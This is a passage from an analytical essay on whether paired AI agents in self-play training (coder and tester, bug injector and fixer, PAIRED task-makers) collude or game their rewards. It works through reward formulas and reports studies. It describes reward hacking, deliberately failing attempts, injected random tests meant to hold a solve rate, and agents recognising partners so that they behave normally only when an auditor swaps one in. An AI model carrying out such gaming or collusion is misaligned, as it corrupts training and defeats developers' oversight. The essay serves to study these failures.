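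Wang and colleagues expect self-collusion when a single model can see the programs, but their experiments did not test this condition. Their appendix explains that they hid the programs from the single model to reduce the risk of reward hacking. To support their claim about self-collusion, they cite work by Denison and colleagues on reward tampering in language models, which concerns gaming by one agent rather than a coder and tester covering for each other.

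### When one model would collude with itself

A single model's incentive to write weak tests for itself depends on which reward training assigns to the tests. Suppose Code-A1's formulas are used with no stored tests, and the model writes two sets of valid tests for one program. The program passes half of the strict set and all of the lenient set.

| | Red reward | Blue reward | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
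| Strict tests | 0.75 | 0.5 | 1.25 |
| Lenient tests | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 |

GRPO compares each test set's reward with the average for its group. If the tests receive only the red reward, the average is 0.625. The strict set scores 0.125 above it and the lenient set 0.125 below, so training makes strict tests more likely. If the same tests from the same model receive the sum of both rewards, the average is 1.375. The lenient set is then above the average and the strict set below it, so training makes lenient tests more likely.

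The general rule can be written as an update to the shared weights:

update ∝ A_red × ∇log p(tests) + A_blue × ∇log p(program)

Each ∇log p term is the direction to move the weights to make that piece of text more likely, and each A is the group-relative advantage for that role. The blue advantage multiplies only the program's term, so none of the reward the blue agent gets from lenient tests is credited to the text of the tests. The claim about self-collusion requires a different update, in which the tests are also credited for the program's success.

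The same holds for an injector, the role that writes bugs. If it has its own reward, as in Choi and colleagues' system, it gains nothing directly when the model repairs an easy bug. Writing easier bugs would increase the injector's reward only if the designer added the repair reward to it.

Splitting the roles between two models doesn't by itself prevent collusion either. If a designer gave each of two separate models the pair's total reward, the red model would learn to write lenient tests just as a single model would. Conversely, one model with separate credit for each role has no direct incentive to write lenient tests for itself. *Survive or Collapse* (2026) describes self-play of this second kind, in which the task-setting role is rewarded for difficulty, the solving role is rewarded for success, and the correct answers come from running the program.

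Separate credit also makes it hard for two Code-A1 agents to trade leniency. In the example, lenient tests raise the summed reward by 0.25, but the blue agent gains 0.5 while the red agent loses 0.25. If the blue agent tries to make up for that loss by deliberately failing half of the tests on another program, the red agent recovers its 0.25 and the blue agent loses its 0.5, which leaves both where they started. As long as v stays fixed, no exchange of passed and failed tests can make both agents better off.

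Wang and colleagues' emphasis on hiding the program is also puzzling, because a model with summed credit could write trivial tests that almost any attempt would pass without seeing any program. A model that saw the program could copy a wrong output into the test as the expected answer, but checking the test against Code-A1's reference solution would reveal the error.

Self-collusion can still arise. A designer might have the model write a program and its tests in one response and give the whole response a single score, so the two roles share credit. Training one role can also change the other by accident, since both use the same weights. That could weaken the tests, but the reward would not be steering the model toward weaker tests.

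### What single-model systems report

*Co-Evolving LLM Coder and Unit Tester via Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes CURE, a useful comparison because one model is both coder and tester, with separate credit for each role. The model writes 16 programs and 16 tests for each problem. A program's reward is the number of trusted tests it passes. The model's own tests don't count towards this reward, so lenient tests can't raise it.

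The test-writing role has a separate reward. If every correct program passes a test, the test earns one point for each wrong program that fails it. If any correct program fails, the test loses one point for each wrong program that passes. Suppose 6 of the 16 programs are correct. A test that all 6 correct programs pass and 7 wrong ones fail earns 7. A test that every program passes earns 0. A test that one correct program fails and 3 wrong ones pass earns −3. The training procedure normalises the rewards for programs and tests separately, then updates the model on each in turn.

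With this scheme, CURE's test accuracy rose by an average of 37.8 percentage points for the 7B and 14B models, and its program accuracy rose by 5.3. Wang, Yang and colleagues also tried a simpler reward, which gave a test 1 if all the correct programs passed it and 0 otherwise. Under that rule, wrong programs passed correct tests 42.2% of the time, compared with 36.5% under the full reward. A trivial test gets the maximum reward under the simpler rule, so self-collusion isn't needed to explain the weaker tests.

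CURE doesn't test the missing Code-A1 condition, though, because its test-writing role is given only the problem description. Its protection against lenient tests also depends on trusted tests. The survey *LLM-Based Test Generation* (2026) points out that training without reference programs, as in CURE, is not the same as training without reference supervision.

A single model that sets its own problems doesn't necessarily make them easy either. *Towards Understanding Self-play for LLM Reasoning* (2025) examined Absolute Zero Reasoner (AZR), in which one model proposes and solves coding problems, and found that the proposed problems became harder during training. If sharing weights were enough to produce collusion, the problems should have become easier.

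#### Training on agreement

Sol-Ver comes closest to shared credit. In *Learning to Solve and Verify*, Lin, Shen and colleagues (2025) had one model, Llama 3.1 8B, write both programs and tests for the same problems. When a program passed all of its tests, they trained the model to produce more programs and tests like these. The program and its tests thus got credit for agreeing with each other, and no trusted test checked whether they were right. A trivial test that any program would pass could therefore enter the training data.

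A second training step used failures as well. The model learned to prefer passing programs to failing ones, and to prefer the expected answer in an accepted test to other answers it had proposed for the same input. Comparing answers this way doesn't push the model to choose easier inputs, because both answers are for the same input.

Lin and colleagues did notice one way to cheat. If every test for a problem expects the same answer, such as True, a program can pass by always returning True. They therefore selected tests with varied answers, and also ones that exercised as many branches of the program as possible. To make the expected answers more reliable, they had the model answer several times and used the most common result.

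With these guards, the tests became stricter over three rounds of training. Lin and colleagues measured how often known wrong programs passed them. This rate fell from 12.75% to 9.60% on MBPP, a set of simple Python problems, and from 20.76% to 18.63% on the harder LiveCodeBench. The model also wrote better programs, solving 27.24% of LiveCodeBench problems, up from 18.23%.

These figures count against the idea that shared credit quickly ruins the tests, but they could miss self-collusion. The wrong programs came from the original model, before any Sol-Ver training, so a model's tests might get better at catching those old mistakes while letting through the ones it makes now. Running each round's tests on that round's own wrong programs would be a better check for this. Three rounds of training on filtered examples also give a model much less opportunity to find an exploit than a long reinforcement-learning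 run would.

### Shared mistakes and partners that don't learn

A program and its tests can agree on a wrong answer without any reward for agreeing. If the same model writes both, it may misread the problem the same way each time. *CoSPlay* (2026), which has a model generate and refine programs and tests without further training, includes a step to break up false agreement between a minority of programs and the tests that support them. *Information-Gain Rewards over Diversity-Pruned Tests* (2026) warns that a version of its method without trusted tests would have to deal with coordinated errors between coder and tester.

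Using two models reduces this risk only if they make different mistakes. Code-A1's two agents start from the same trained model, so they begin with the same blind spots. The red agent gets no reward for a fault it misses, which gives it a reason to overcome those blind spots. But if the reference solution contains the same mistake as the program, the checker will replace the test's right answer with the wrong one, and the faulty program will pass.

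Designers may also want to separate the roles for reasons unrelated to collusion. *DARC* (2026) argues from a simple mathematical model that training a question-setter and a solver together is inherently unstable. The question-setter aims for questions that the solver gets right half the time, and that target changes whenever the solver improves. Separating an unstable pair may therefore improve its performance even if the agents were never colluding.

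A stricter form of separation is to train only one of the agents. *ATGEN* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2025) trains a Qwen model as the red agent, which writes tests, and takes the programs from GPT-4o-mini, which is not trained. The system samples many programs and keeps those that pass the red agent's current test but fail the trusted tests, so it selects for mistakes that the red agent is missing. The red agent earns its reward for breaking a program only if a reference solution confirms the expected answer.

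The 7B red agent wrote a correct test that exposed the bug in 36.99% of cases, compared with 16.24% for an earlier model of the same size that had learned from fixed examples. Li and colleagues changed several things at once, so the improvement can't all be attributed to the fixed partner. Using a fixed partner does rule out learned cooperation between the two, because GPT-4o-mini can't adapt to the red agent or learn to reciprocate. But the blue agent also doesn't improve during this training.

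## The view that the red agent can spoil the training without a partner

The red agent can exploit its own reward even when opposed rewards give the two agents little reason to help each other. Wei and colleagues, from Meta and two universities, warn of this in an appendix on what deeper training might produce. Their system, Self-play SWE-RL, worked well in the experiments they presented at the ICML machine-learning conference in 2026.

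### One model that breaks and repairs software

In Self-play SWE-RL, a single model with 32 billion weights plays both roles. As the injector, it receives a real code repository with the software needed to run it, but no instructions for running the tests. It works out how to run them, then creates a bug by deleting large pieces of code or undoing an old change from the repository's history. It also deletes or weakens some tests to help hide the bug. A checker runs the tests on the original and altered code to confirm the bug is real.

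As the blue agent, the model receives the broken code and the tests that the injector removed, which specify what the repaired program must do. It makes eight separate repair attempts. The system restores the original test files before grading each attempt, so the blue agent can't pass by editing the tests. If an attempt fails, the resulting code can become a new bug for the blue agent to repair.

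The blue agent earns 1 for an attempt that passes all the tests and −1 for any other. The injector's reward depends on the solve rate s:

red = −1 if the bug fails the checks

red = −0.8 if s = 0 or s = 1

red = 1 − 1.8s if s is strictly between 0 and 1

The injector receives a reward of 0.775 for a bug that the blue agent fixes in one of eight attempts and −0.575 for one that it fixes in seven, so the reward is highest for bugs that are hard but not impossible to fix. Wei and colleagues penalized impossible and trivial bugs less than invalid ones so that the injector could still learn from a valid bug of the wrong difficulty.

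After training, the model solved 10.4 percentage points more of SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software issues, and 7.8 points more of SWE-Bench Pro, a harder set of 731. Wei and colleagues put the standard error on SWE-bench Verified at about 2 points. Throughout training, the model scored higher than a version that learned from human-written issue descriptions and tests for the same repositories. The benchmark issues are written in ordinary English and the self-play bugs were never described that way, so the model had learned more than how to fix bugs it had made itself.

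Other groups have measured smaller gains with their own versions of the method. In *Socratic-SWE*, Xiao, Jiao and colleagues (2026) adapted it to a model with 9 billion weights, whose score on SWE-bench Verified rose from 42.6% to 47.0%. Liang and colleagues saw a rise from 27.7% to 29.1% on SWE-Bench Pro. Both groups used it as a baseline for their own methods, with different models and training data, so the smaller gains don't show that anything went wrong between the two roles.

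### How much the two roles could gain together

The blue agent's average reward on a bug is s − (1 − s), or 2s − 1. For any s strictly between 0 and 1, adding the injector's reward gives:

(1 − 1.8s) + (2s − 1) = 0.2s

The sum never exceeds 0.2, so one injection and one average repair give the pair almost no combined reward. If the injector replaced a bug that the blue agent fixes a quarter of the time with one it always fixes, the sum would rise by only 0.15.

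However, the blue agent makes eight attempts at each bug. Counting all of them gives:

(1 − 1.8s) + 8(2s − 1) = −7 + 14.2s

| Successful attempts | Red reward | Average blue reward | Red plus average blue | Red plus all eight attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.8 | −1 | −1.8 | −8.8 |
| 1 | 0.775 | −0.75 | 0.025 | −5.225 |
| 4 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 7 | −0.575 | 0.75 | 0.175 | 5.425 |
| 8 | −0.8 | 1 | 0.2 | 7.2 |

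Training that maximised the total in the last column would favour trivial bugs, which score 7.2 each. It would even favour an invalid bug, which scores −1 and leads to no repair attempts, over a valid bug that the blue agent fixes three times out of eight, for which the total is −1.675.

The actual training doesn't maximise either sum. Wei and colleagues took their training algorithm from *CWM* (2025), the technical report on their starting model. The algorithm is a version of GRPO that doesn't divide by the standard deviation. As in ordinary GRPO, the blue agent learns nothing from a trivial bug that it fixes eight times out of eight. The injector gets −0.8 for the same bug, so training makes such bugs less likely whenever its other bugs score higher. Each role gets credit only for its own work, so the injector receives none of the blue agent's 8 points for fixing an easy bug.

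Deliberate failure by the blue agent wouldn't help the pair either. Each attempt it spoils lowers its own reward by 2, from 1 to −1, and raises the red agent's by only 0.225, as long as at least one other attempt succeeds.

The blue agent might also try to make extra work for itself. A failed repair can become a new bug with its own rewards, so the agent could fail once, leave something easy to fix, and earn rewards for the attempts that follow. This resembles the planting scheme but needs only one agent, and separate scoring removes the incentive here too.

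### How the injector could succeed alone

The injector's formula seems to favour bugs with a solve rate barely above zero. But with only eight attempts, the blue agent will usually fail every time on a bug that hard. If each attempt has a 5% chance of success, all eight fail 66% of the time, and the injector gets −0.8 instead of a high reward. Let p be the chance that any one attempt succeeds. The injector's expected reward is then:

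1 − 1.8p − 1.8(1 − p)⁸

The last term is the reward lost when every attempt fails. Wei and colleagues put the best value of p at around 0.2. Solving the formula exactly gives 0.26, at which the injector earns an average of 0.37 per bug. The best value doesn't depend on the size of the 0.8 penalty, but it does depend on the number of attempts, and with 16 attempts it would be 0.17.

#### Built-in randomness

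An ordinary bug gets easier to fix as the blue agent improves, so the injector has to keep finding new ones. Wei and colleagues point out that an injector with enough freedom could set the solve rate directly. If it controls the tests, it could write one that passes at random about a fifth of the time, whatever the code does. If the designer required tests to give the same result every time, the injector could make the result depend on the exact text of the submitted code. Any one patch would then always get the same result, but different patches would pass or fail as if by chance. If the injector can't control the tests, it could put the random behaviour into the program itself and make the code too tangled for the blue agent to find it.

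Wei and colleagues call this the dominant challenger. In game theory, a dominant strategy is one that is best whatever the other player does. They concede in a footnote that the name isn't strictly accurate, because the blue agent could still lower the solve rate by failing on purpose, though it would only hurt itself by doing so.

These bugs harm the blue agent's training. Suppose two of the blue agent's eight attempts pass by luck. The average reward is −0.5, so each lucky attempt gets an advantage of +1.5 and each unlucky one gets −0.5. Training then makes the two lucky attempts more likely, although they were no better than the other six.

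#### One adjustable kind of difficulty

The injector could also find one type of problem whose difficulty it can adjust, then set only that type. Wei and colleagues call this the tunnel-vision challenger. Their example is long multiplication, where the injector makes the numbers longer whenever the blue agent improves. In software, the injector might hide the same type of bug under more and more layers of confusing code.

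The injector can also chain problems together. Suppose the blue agent has a 70% chance of fixing a certain kind of bug. If the injector puts four such bugs into one task and the blue agent must fix them all, its chance of success is 0.7⁴, or 24%, which is close to ideal for the injector. Once the blue agent improves to 90%, the injector can use 13 bugs to bring the chance back to 25%. The blue agent learns from this, but only about that one kind of bug.

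#### Why neither strategy needs a partner

Both strategies pass the replacement test for a solo exploit, because the injector still gets its full reward when the blue agent is honest and always does its best. With long multiplication or chained bugs, the scheme even relies on that effort, since the problems are hard for an agent that is really trying.

With the random test, the injector would gain nothing from a willing partner. The eight attempts are independent samples, so the blue agent could help only by failing at a chosen rate. The injector's expected reward would still peak at 0.37, which it can reach alone. At the solve rate that produces this peak, the blue agent averages −0.49. Collusion between roles that shared credit would push the solve rate toward 1, whereas these solo strategies hold it near 0.26, so a developer could tell them apart by watching the solve rate.

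Wei and colleagues worked out these strategies in theory and don't report seeing either in training. They add that even a superintelligent injector might not find them if it were unaware of its own training setup.

### Milder versions in other experiments

The closest observed case of built-in randomness comes from *Survive or Collapse*. In its experiments, one small model both wrote Python programs and predicted what they would print. The writing role received a higher reward when the predictions were wrong. A filter normally ran each program twice and discarded it unless it worked and gave the same output both times. With the filter off, the model began writing programs whose output depended on random ordering inside Python, how decimal numbers were displayed, or side effects.

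Prediction accuracy started at about 14% and, without the filter, fell to 0.2% in one run and 0.6% in another, even though the predicting role was graded against the programs' real output. A comparable run with the filter reached 71%. The researchers then repeated the experiment in a toy language in which every valid program has exactly one answer. In that language, accuracy without the filter stayed near its starting level, which supports their view that ambiguous programs caused the drop in Python.

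The task was predicting output rather than repairing bugs, and switching off the filter also let in programs that didn't run. There is also no sign that the model planned the randomness. Its reward had no penalty for impossible tasks, so unpredictable programs earned high rewards. Running each program twice caught this accidental version, but it wouldn't catch a test whose result depends on the text of the submitted code.

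A problem similar to tunnel vision has appeared in mathematics. In *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*, Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026) trained one model to pose theorems and another to prove them in Lean, a language that lets a computer check proofs. They wanted the prover to solve a fixed set of about 3,300 problems, and each invented theorem was meant to be a stepping stone to one of these. When the theorem-posing model's reward depended only on the prover's solve rate, it drifted toward long statements full of "or" clauses. Eventually, more than 80% of its theorems had conclusions of this kind, compared with fewer than 10% of the target problems.

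The drifting problem-setter produced more problems that the prover could learn from, yet the prover solved fewer of the targets. Bailey and colleagues reduced the drift by having a third copy of the model score each theorem for relevance and clarity. They estimate that the prover would eventually solve 67.1% of the targets with this scoring and 65.5% without it. The drift therefore did modest harm, and a drifting problem-setter was still better than one they didn't train. The two models had separate weights, so the drift didn't depend on one model filling both roles.

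### What the ablations imply about collusion

Wei and colleagues also ran ablations, experiments that change one part of a system to see what it contributes. Two of them are relevant to collusion.

In one, they asked the model to introduce bugs, without telling it to delete large pieces of code or undo old changes. The model tended to make trivial one-line edits, such as setting a variable to 1 instead of 0. The blue agent still improved, but less than it did with the other instructions.

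A developer can't conclude from a stream of easy bugs alone that two agents are colluding. Two agents with shared credit would produce trivial bugs, but a single model may also produce them without any collusion. The injector in Self-play SWE-RL probably made one-line edits by default, since it loses reward when the blue agent fixes a bug every time, and better instructions were enough to get harder bugs.

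In the other ablation, Wei and colleagues removed the solve rate from the injector's reward. The injector earned 1 for any bug that passed the checks and −1 for any that failed. The blue agent did almost as well as before. Wei and colleagues suspect that the solve rate is too noisy a signal, because the injector can learn little about what made a bug hard from a single number based on eight attempts.

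If so, the injector was barely responding to the blue agent's success. An injector that can't learn to adjust difficulty is unlikely to hold the solve rate at its ideal value or to learn a trade in which the blue agent fails in return for easier bugs. This is some evidence against both kinds of failure in these runs, which lasted 150 training steps. A more capable model might make better use of the signal.

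The simpler reward looks safer because the injector no longer gains when the blue agent fails, but the injector also no longer loses anything by making bugs easy. The combined reward for one valid bug and one average repair becomes 1 + (2s − 1) = 2s, ten times as much as under the original formula. If a designer gave both roles credit for that sum, the incentive to produce trivial bugs would be much stronger.

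Wei and colleagues could not scale up because training became unstable and the model started to produce gibberish, a cruder failure than any of these strategies. According to *CWM*, gibberish can spread during training on software tasks without a plan or a partner, because an attempt that contains some occasionally succeeds and the reward then reinforces it.

### Drift toward unrealistic bugs

Wei and colleagues expect a strong injector to ruin the training eventually, so they recommend restraining it. They would base its bugs on a large and varied collection of real code, keep it close to its original instructions, and stop self-play before the injector finds its best strategy. Choi and colleagues tested a related remedy, anchoring, which uses examples of realistic bugs to steer the injector.

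The experiments used short Python programs and a model with 7 billion weights. The injector could edit a correct program in any way. For each of 900 tasks, it wrote four candidate bugs, and the blue agent made four attempts at each valid one. Under the reward rules described earlier, the medium band ran from 0.25 to 0.75, so any mixture of successes and failures earned the injector a reward of 1. The penalty was 0.2 if all four attempts succeeded or all failed, and 1 for an invalid bug.

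Choi and colleagues built a benchmark called BugSourceBench to see whether the blue agent was learning anything generally useful. It contains the same programming tasks with bugs from four sources. In one set, people introduced bugs into correct programs. In another, people edited a model's faulty program while keeping it faulty. The other two sets contain the natural mistakes of two models, Qwen-7B and gpt-oss-20b.

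The contest between the roles worked as intended. As the injector trained, a frozen copy of the blue agent fixed fewer of its bugs, and as the blue agent trained, it fixed more of the bugs from a frozen injector. On BugSourceBench, however, the blue agent improved at first and then got worse, especially on bugs that people had written or edited. Choi and colleagues attribute this to the drift described earlier.

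The frozen copy of the blue agent no longer learns, so it can't enter a new arrangement to collude with the injector. Its falling fix rate therefore suggests that the bugs were getting harder. If the blue agent still in training had been failing on purpose in return for favours, an independent measure of difficulty might not have changed.

#### How much anchoring helped

Choi and colleagues collected 900 reference bugs, split equally among the four sources and separate from the test tasks. The injector earned a small bonus when its edit resembled the nearest reference bugs, as measured by a model that turns code changes into lists of numbers and compares them. In some training rounds, the blue agent received a reference bug instead of a generated one.

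The table gives the percentage of bugs fixed on 127 test tasks, using the version of each model that did best on separate validation tasks.

| | Average | Human bugs | Human-edited model bugs | Qwen-7B bugs | gpt-oss-20b bugs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 25.8 | 58.3 | 30.8 | 7.1 | 7.0 |
| Ordinary self-play | 29.1 | 63.7 | 31.5 | 8.7 | 12.6 |
| Anchored self-play | 36.1 | 65.0 | 37.0 | 21.3 | 21.3 |

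Anchoring raised the average by 7.0 points. The bonus alone raised it to 30.9% and the reference bugs alone to 29.5%, so most of the gain required both. A blue agent that trained on reference bugs alongside bugs from an untrained injector reached only 27.9%, so exposure to realistic bugs alone doesn't explain the result.

The drift also seems to have done limited harm. At its best, ordinary self-play scored 63.7% on human bugs, compared with 58.3% for the untrained model, so the harm was a decline from an earlier peak. When Choi and colleagues repeated the experiment with a different starting model, ordinary self-play finished below the untrained model on human bugs, but only by 0.8 points, or about one bug in 127. Anchoring added just 1.3 points to the best self-play score on human bugs and helped much more with the models' mistakes.

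Choi and colleagues trained the injector and the blue agent as separate models to test whether shared weights caused the drift, but the drift remained. Ordinary self-play averaged 20.9% with shared weights and 19.6% with separate ones, both below the untrained model's score. These scores are well below the 29.1% in the main comparison, perhaps because they come from later in training. Choi and colleagues conclude that the drift comes from a reward based only on tests. Using separate models may still remove one route to collusion.

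### Why a solo failure doesn't rule out a joint one

These results show that collusion isn't needed to explain poor training. The two agents could still collude if the red agent couldn't do as well alone. For example, if the checker catches random tests and an anchoring bonus discourages strange bugs, the red agent may have to rely on the blue agent to keep the solve rate in the right range.

Whether that would be worthwhile depends on the reward formula. If the blue agent can fix every bug the injector can write, then under Wei and colleagues' rules, failing at the rate best for the injector would raise the injector's reward from −0.8 to an average of 0.37, a gain of 1.17. But it would lower the blue agent's own average from 1 to −0.49, a loss of 1.49 on each of its eight attempts. No exchange of favours on those terms could leave both agents better off.

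Choi and colleagues' rules come closer to permitting a deal. If the blue agent fixes a bug in all four attempts, it earns 4 and the injector gets −0.2, for a total of 3.8. If it spoils exactly one attempt, it earns 3 and the injector earns 1, for a total of 4. The blue agent can't reliably spoil exactly one, because it makes each attempt without knowing how the others went. It could fail at random about 6% of the time, but that would raise the expected total by only 0.02. A larger bonus for medium difficulty would increase that gain.

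The injector's ability to exploit a difficulty-based reward also isn't evidence of how agents would respond to flat fees. Neither Wei and colleagues nor Choi and colleagues report looking for coordination between the roles, so although their runs produced no obvious collusion, a subtle form could have gone unnoticed.

A remedy for solo exploitation can also give the agents a common interest. In *Language Self-Play For Data-Free Training*, Kuba, Gu and colleagues (2025) had one model both write instructions and respond to them in a zero-sum game, with a separate model scoring the responses. In some experiments, play eventually degenerated into what they call "adversarial nonsense". In their example, the responding role learned to answer most requests in Python, whether or not it helped, because one scoring model gave high marks to answers written in Python.

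Kuba and colleagues solved this by having the original model rate the quality of each instruction and response, and adding the rating to both roles' rewards. Training could then continue more or less indefinitely, but the game was no longer zero-sum. The original rewards still cancelled out, so the pair's total reward was twice the rating. Both roles benefited from anything that raised the rating, so if they found a style of instruction and response that scored well without being useful, neither would have a reason to abandon it.

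## Do learning agents coordinate without being told to?

The trades described so far were derived from reward formulas, which can't show whether agents would learn to make them. There is no clear reported case among the red-blue systems described above. The nearest evidence comes from agents that play games or control simulated robots, programs that set prices, and language models that compete in simulated markets.

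### A task-maker with an ally

The training method PAIRED deliberately gives one agent a reason to help another. It trains a task-maker and two solvers: the protagonist, which the developer wants to improve, and the antagonist, which serves as a comparison and is allied with the task-maker. *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* (Dennis, Jaques and colleagues, 2020) introduced this arrangement because a task-maker rewarded only when a solver fails tends to make impossible tasks.

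PAIRED bases all three rewards on regret, which it estimates from the two solvers' scores on the same task:

regret = antagonist's score − protagonist's score

The task-maker and the antagonist each earn the regret, which is the antagonist's score minus the protagonist's, and the protagonist earns its negative. If the antagonist scores 0.9 on a maze and the protagonist scores 0.2, the allies each earn 0.7 and the protagonist earns −0.7. An impossible maze gives both solvers 0, and a trivial one might give both 0.9, so the regret is zero either way. If faster solutions score higher, the task-maker does best with the easiest maze that the antagonist can solve and the protagonist can't.

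The three rewards add up to the regret, so the game isn't zero-sum. The design relies on the two allies' shared interest in increasing the regret. Dennis and colleagues treat the allies as a single player in their proof. If the allies find their best joint reply to the protagonist, and the protagonist finds its best reply to them, the protagonist ends up with the smallest possible worst-case regret.

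This worked well with mazes. The trained protagonist solved two difficult, unseen mazes in 40% and 18% of trials, compared with 10% and 0% for a solver trained against a task-maker with no antagonist. The task-maker had to finish each maze before the solvers entered, and both solvers faced the same one, so it couldn't make a maze easier for its ally alone.

#### The reported collusion

In another experiment, the task-maker could treat the solvers differently. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of 26 accounts of surprising behaviour by AI systems, reports that Dennis and colleagues also tried PAIRED on a simulated robot learning to move. The task-maker changed the resistance of a joint while the robot was moving, so it could respond to what each solver did.

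Training failed. The task-maker appeared to tell the two solvers apart, applying noticeably stronger forces to the protagonist and making the task easier for the antagonist. This widened the gap between their scores and increased the allies' reward, but the protagonist no longer got a fair test of its weaknesses.

Dharna and colleagues did not fully establish how the task-maker told the solvers apart. They suggest that the two solvers had begun to move differently, so the robot's current position revealed which one was controlling it. They add that the antagonist might have learned to return to positions that the task-maker could recognise.

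Under the replacement test, whether this was collusion depends on how the task-maker recognised the antagonist. If it did so from the antagonist's ordinary movements, an honest antagonist would have received the same help, and the task-maker alone was gaming the reward. If the antagonist had learned to identify itself, the scheme needed both agents and was collusion. Dharna and colleagues call the behaviour collusion, but they say only that the antagonist may have played a part. They give no figures for the forces or the scores, and they describe no trial in which the task-maker couldn't see which solver it faced.

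Dennis and colleagues' original paper also describes a similar experiment that succeeded. The task-maker applied forces to the joints of a simulated hopping robot at every step, yet the task stayed solvable. The protagonist trained this way coped better with unfamiliar weights and friction than one trained without an antagonist. Letting a task-maker act during an attempt therefore doesn't always lead to favouritism.

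Most red-blue pairs have no equivalent of the antagonist. The danger would arise if a developer trained two blue agents and rewarded the injector for bugs that one could fix and the other couldn't. If the injector could choose a different bug for each agent, it might then give its ally easy ones. Giving both agents the same broken program would prevent this, but the injector could still choose a kind of bug that only its ally had learned to fix.

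Gur, Jaques and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Environment Generation for Learning to Navigate the Web*, removed the permanent ally. Their version of PAIRED treats whichever solver scores higher as the antagonist, and gives the task-maker this reward:

max(A, B) − ½(A + B)

A and B are the two solvers' scores, and the formula equals half the gap between them. Each solver earns reward for its own performance, so the weaker one always has a reason to catch up. Gur and colleagues made the change because training could stall if a fixed antagonist stopped improving. They worried more about allies failing to coordinate than about them coordinating too well.

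### Agents that recognise their partners

Dharna and colleagues suggest that collaborating agents can start to collude if they can identify each other. They cite an experiment with Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see each other's cards but not their own. Players give each other limited hints and try to build five stacks of cards in order. A perfect score is 25, and a team that makes three bad plays scores 0.

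In *Adversarial Diversity in Hanabi*, Cui, Lupu and colleagues (2023) wanted to train agents with a new style of play. As a baseline, they rewarded an agent for scoring well with a copy of itself and badly with a particular existing agent. A new style that was incompatible with the existing agent's would satisfy both aims.

As a shortcut, the baseline agents learned to recognise when their partner wasn't a copy and then ruin the game by playing cards they knew would fail. They averaged almost 24 points with copies of themselves and almost 0 with the agents they had trained against. Cui and colleagues counted between 1.14 and 2.36 of these deliberate bad plays per game, depending on the partner, compared with about 0.06 for an ordinary agent playing with its own copy.

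The baseline agents also sabotaged games with partners they hadn't trained against, averaging 1.57 bad plays per game. They had apparently learned to detect any partner that didn't play as they did. The game had no channel for announcing who was playing, so they must have recognized these partners from their ordinary moves.

This experiment shows recognition rather than collusion, because the designers explicitly rewarded the agents for doing badly with one partner and wanted two copies to play well together. But a red-blue pair could use the same ability to collude. If a blue agent can recognise its usual partner's code by its style, it could go easy on that partner and behave normally when an auditor substitutes another.

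Cui and colleagues prevented most of the sabotage by making the partner's identity unpredictable. At each step, they chose again whether to score the agent's move as if its partner were a copy of itself or the existing agent. They also reinterpreted the earlier moves to fit that choice, so the agent couldn't use the history to work out which partner it had. The rate of sabotage fell to 0.10 or less per game.

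This approach has limits. *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023), which uses the term "handshakes" for the signals that let agents tell partners apart, points out that some situations can only arise with an unfamiliar partner, so reinterpreting the past can't disguise them. *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* (2025) gives an example in which hiding the partner's identity doesn't help. In a small game, agents accept a slightly lower score with their own partner, 0.9, to push the score with other partners down to −1. They make the same harmful moves with everyone, so they don't need to know whom they are playing with.

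### When the task-setter profits from failure

PAIRED's allies had a common interest. In asymmetric self-play, an earlier method, the task-setter gains when the solver struggles, much as an injector does. Sukhbaatar, Lin and colleagues (2017), in *Intrinsic Motivation and Automatic Curricula via Asymmetric Self-Play*, named the two agents Alice and Bob. Alice moves around a simulated world and changes it, for instance by opening a door. Bob must then undo what she did, or repeat it from the same starting point. If Alice takes a steps and Bob takes b steps, their rewards are proportional to:

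Alice = max(0, b − a)

Bob = −b

If Alice takes 5 steps and Bob takes 12, Alice earns 7 and Bob earns −12, so Alice looks for tasks that are quick for her but slow for Bob. Sukhbaatar and colleagues argue that in a simple world with a limited number of positions, the two can reach an equilibrium only when Alice earns nothing. If she still earned reward on some task, Bob would be slower than her at it and could gain by learning a faster route.

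Alice and Bob could both gain by colluding, even though their rewards look opposed. Suppose Alice sets a one-step task and Bob deliberately takes 9 steps to finish it. Alice earns 8 and Bob earns −9, so both do better than before, but Bob learns nothing. Sukhbaatar and colleagues don't report this happening. The arrangement is also fragile, because Bob would earn −1 by finishing the task in one step. Training scores each episode separately, so it would push him to finish quickly.

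In the experiments, the contest produced useful practice. Alice began with easy tasks and set harder ones as Bob improved. In a small world with a door, a key and a light switch, Bob learned to reach a goal much faster than an agent that trained only on that goal.

*Asymmetric Self-Play for Automatic Goal Discovery in Robotic Manipulation* (Plappert, Sampedro and colleagues at OpenAI, 2021) applied the method to a simulated robot arm. Alice moved objects around a table, and Bob had to recreate the arrangement. Alice earned 1 point for setting a valid goal and 5 more if Bob failed. Bob earned 1 point for each object in the right place and 5 more for completing the arrangement.

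If Alice and Bob had each received their combined reward, they would have favoured easy goals. With two objects, a success earns Bob 7 and Alice 1, for a total of 8. If Bob places only one object correctly, he earns 1 and Alice earns 6, for a total of 7. With separate rewards, Alice earns 5 points fewer when Bob succeeds, and she learned to set harder goals. Bob also solved more of the goals set by earlier, fixed versions of Alice. Those versions couldn't have been making the goals easier for him, so he had improved. He could also stack blocks and set a table, tasks the developers had never given him in training.

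Besides learning from opposed rewards, Bob trained on a recording of Alice's solution when he failed. Without these recordings, he learned none of the test tasks. In 20% of games, each agent played against a past version of the other. Plappert and colleagues did this to keep training stable, but it would also disrupt any private arrangement between them, because an agent wouldn't always play with the partner it had adapted to.

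Asymmetric self-play can also fail in a way that resembles collusion. In a maze where the agent could move freely in any direction, Alice sometimes got stuck proposing places that Bob could already handle. Bob had improved faster than she had, so almost everything she tried earned her a reward of 0 and gave her no indication of what to try next. Someone watching only the tasks might have concluded that she was going easy on him. Bob never learned to reach the goal from more than 40% of the starting positions.

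These are small agents from 2017 to 2021, so their behaviour is weak evidence of what a modern language model could plan. They do show that opposed rewards can keep a task-setter from colluding for long enough to be useful, even when both agents could in theory gain from it.

### Programs that learn to keep prices high

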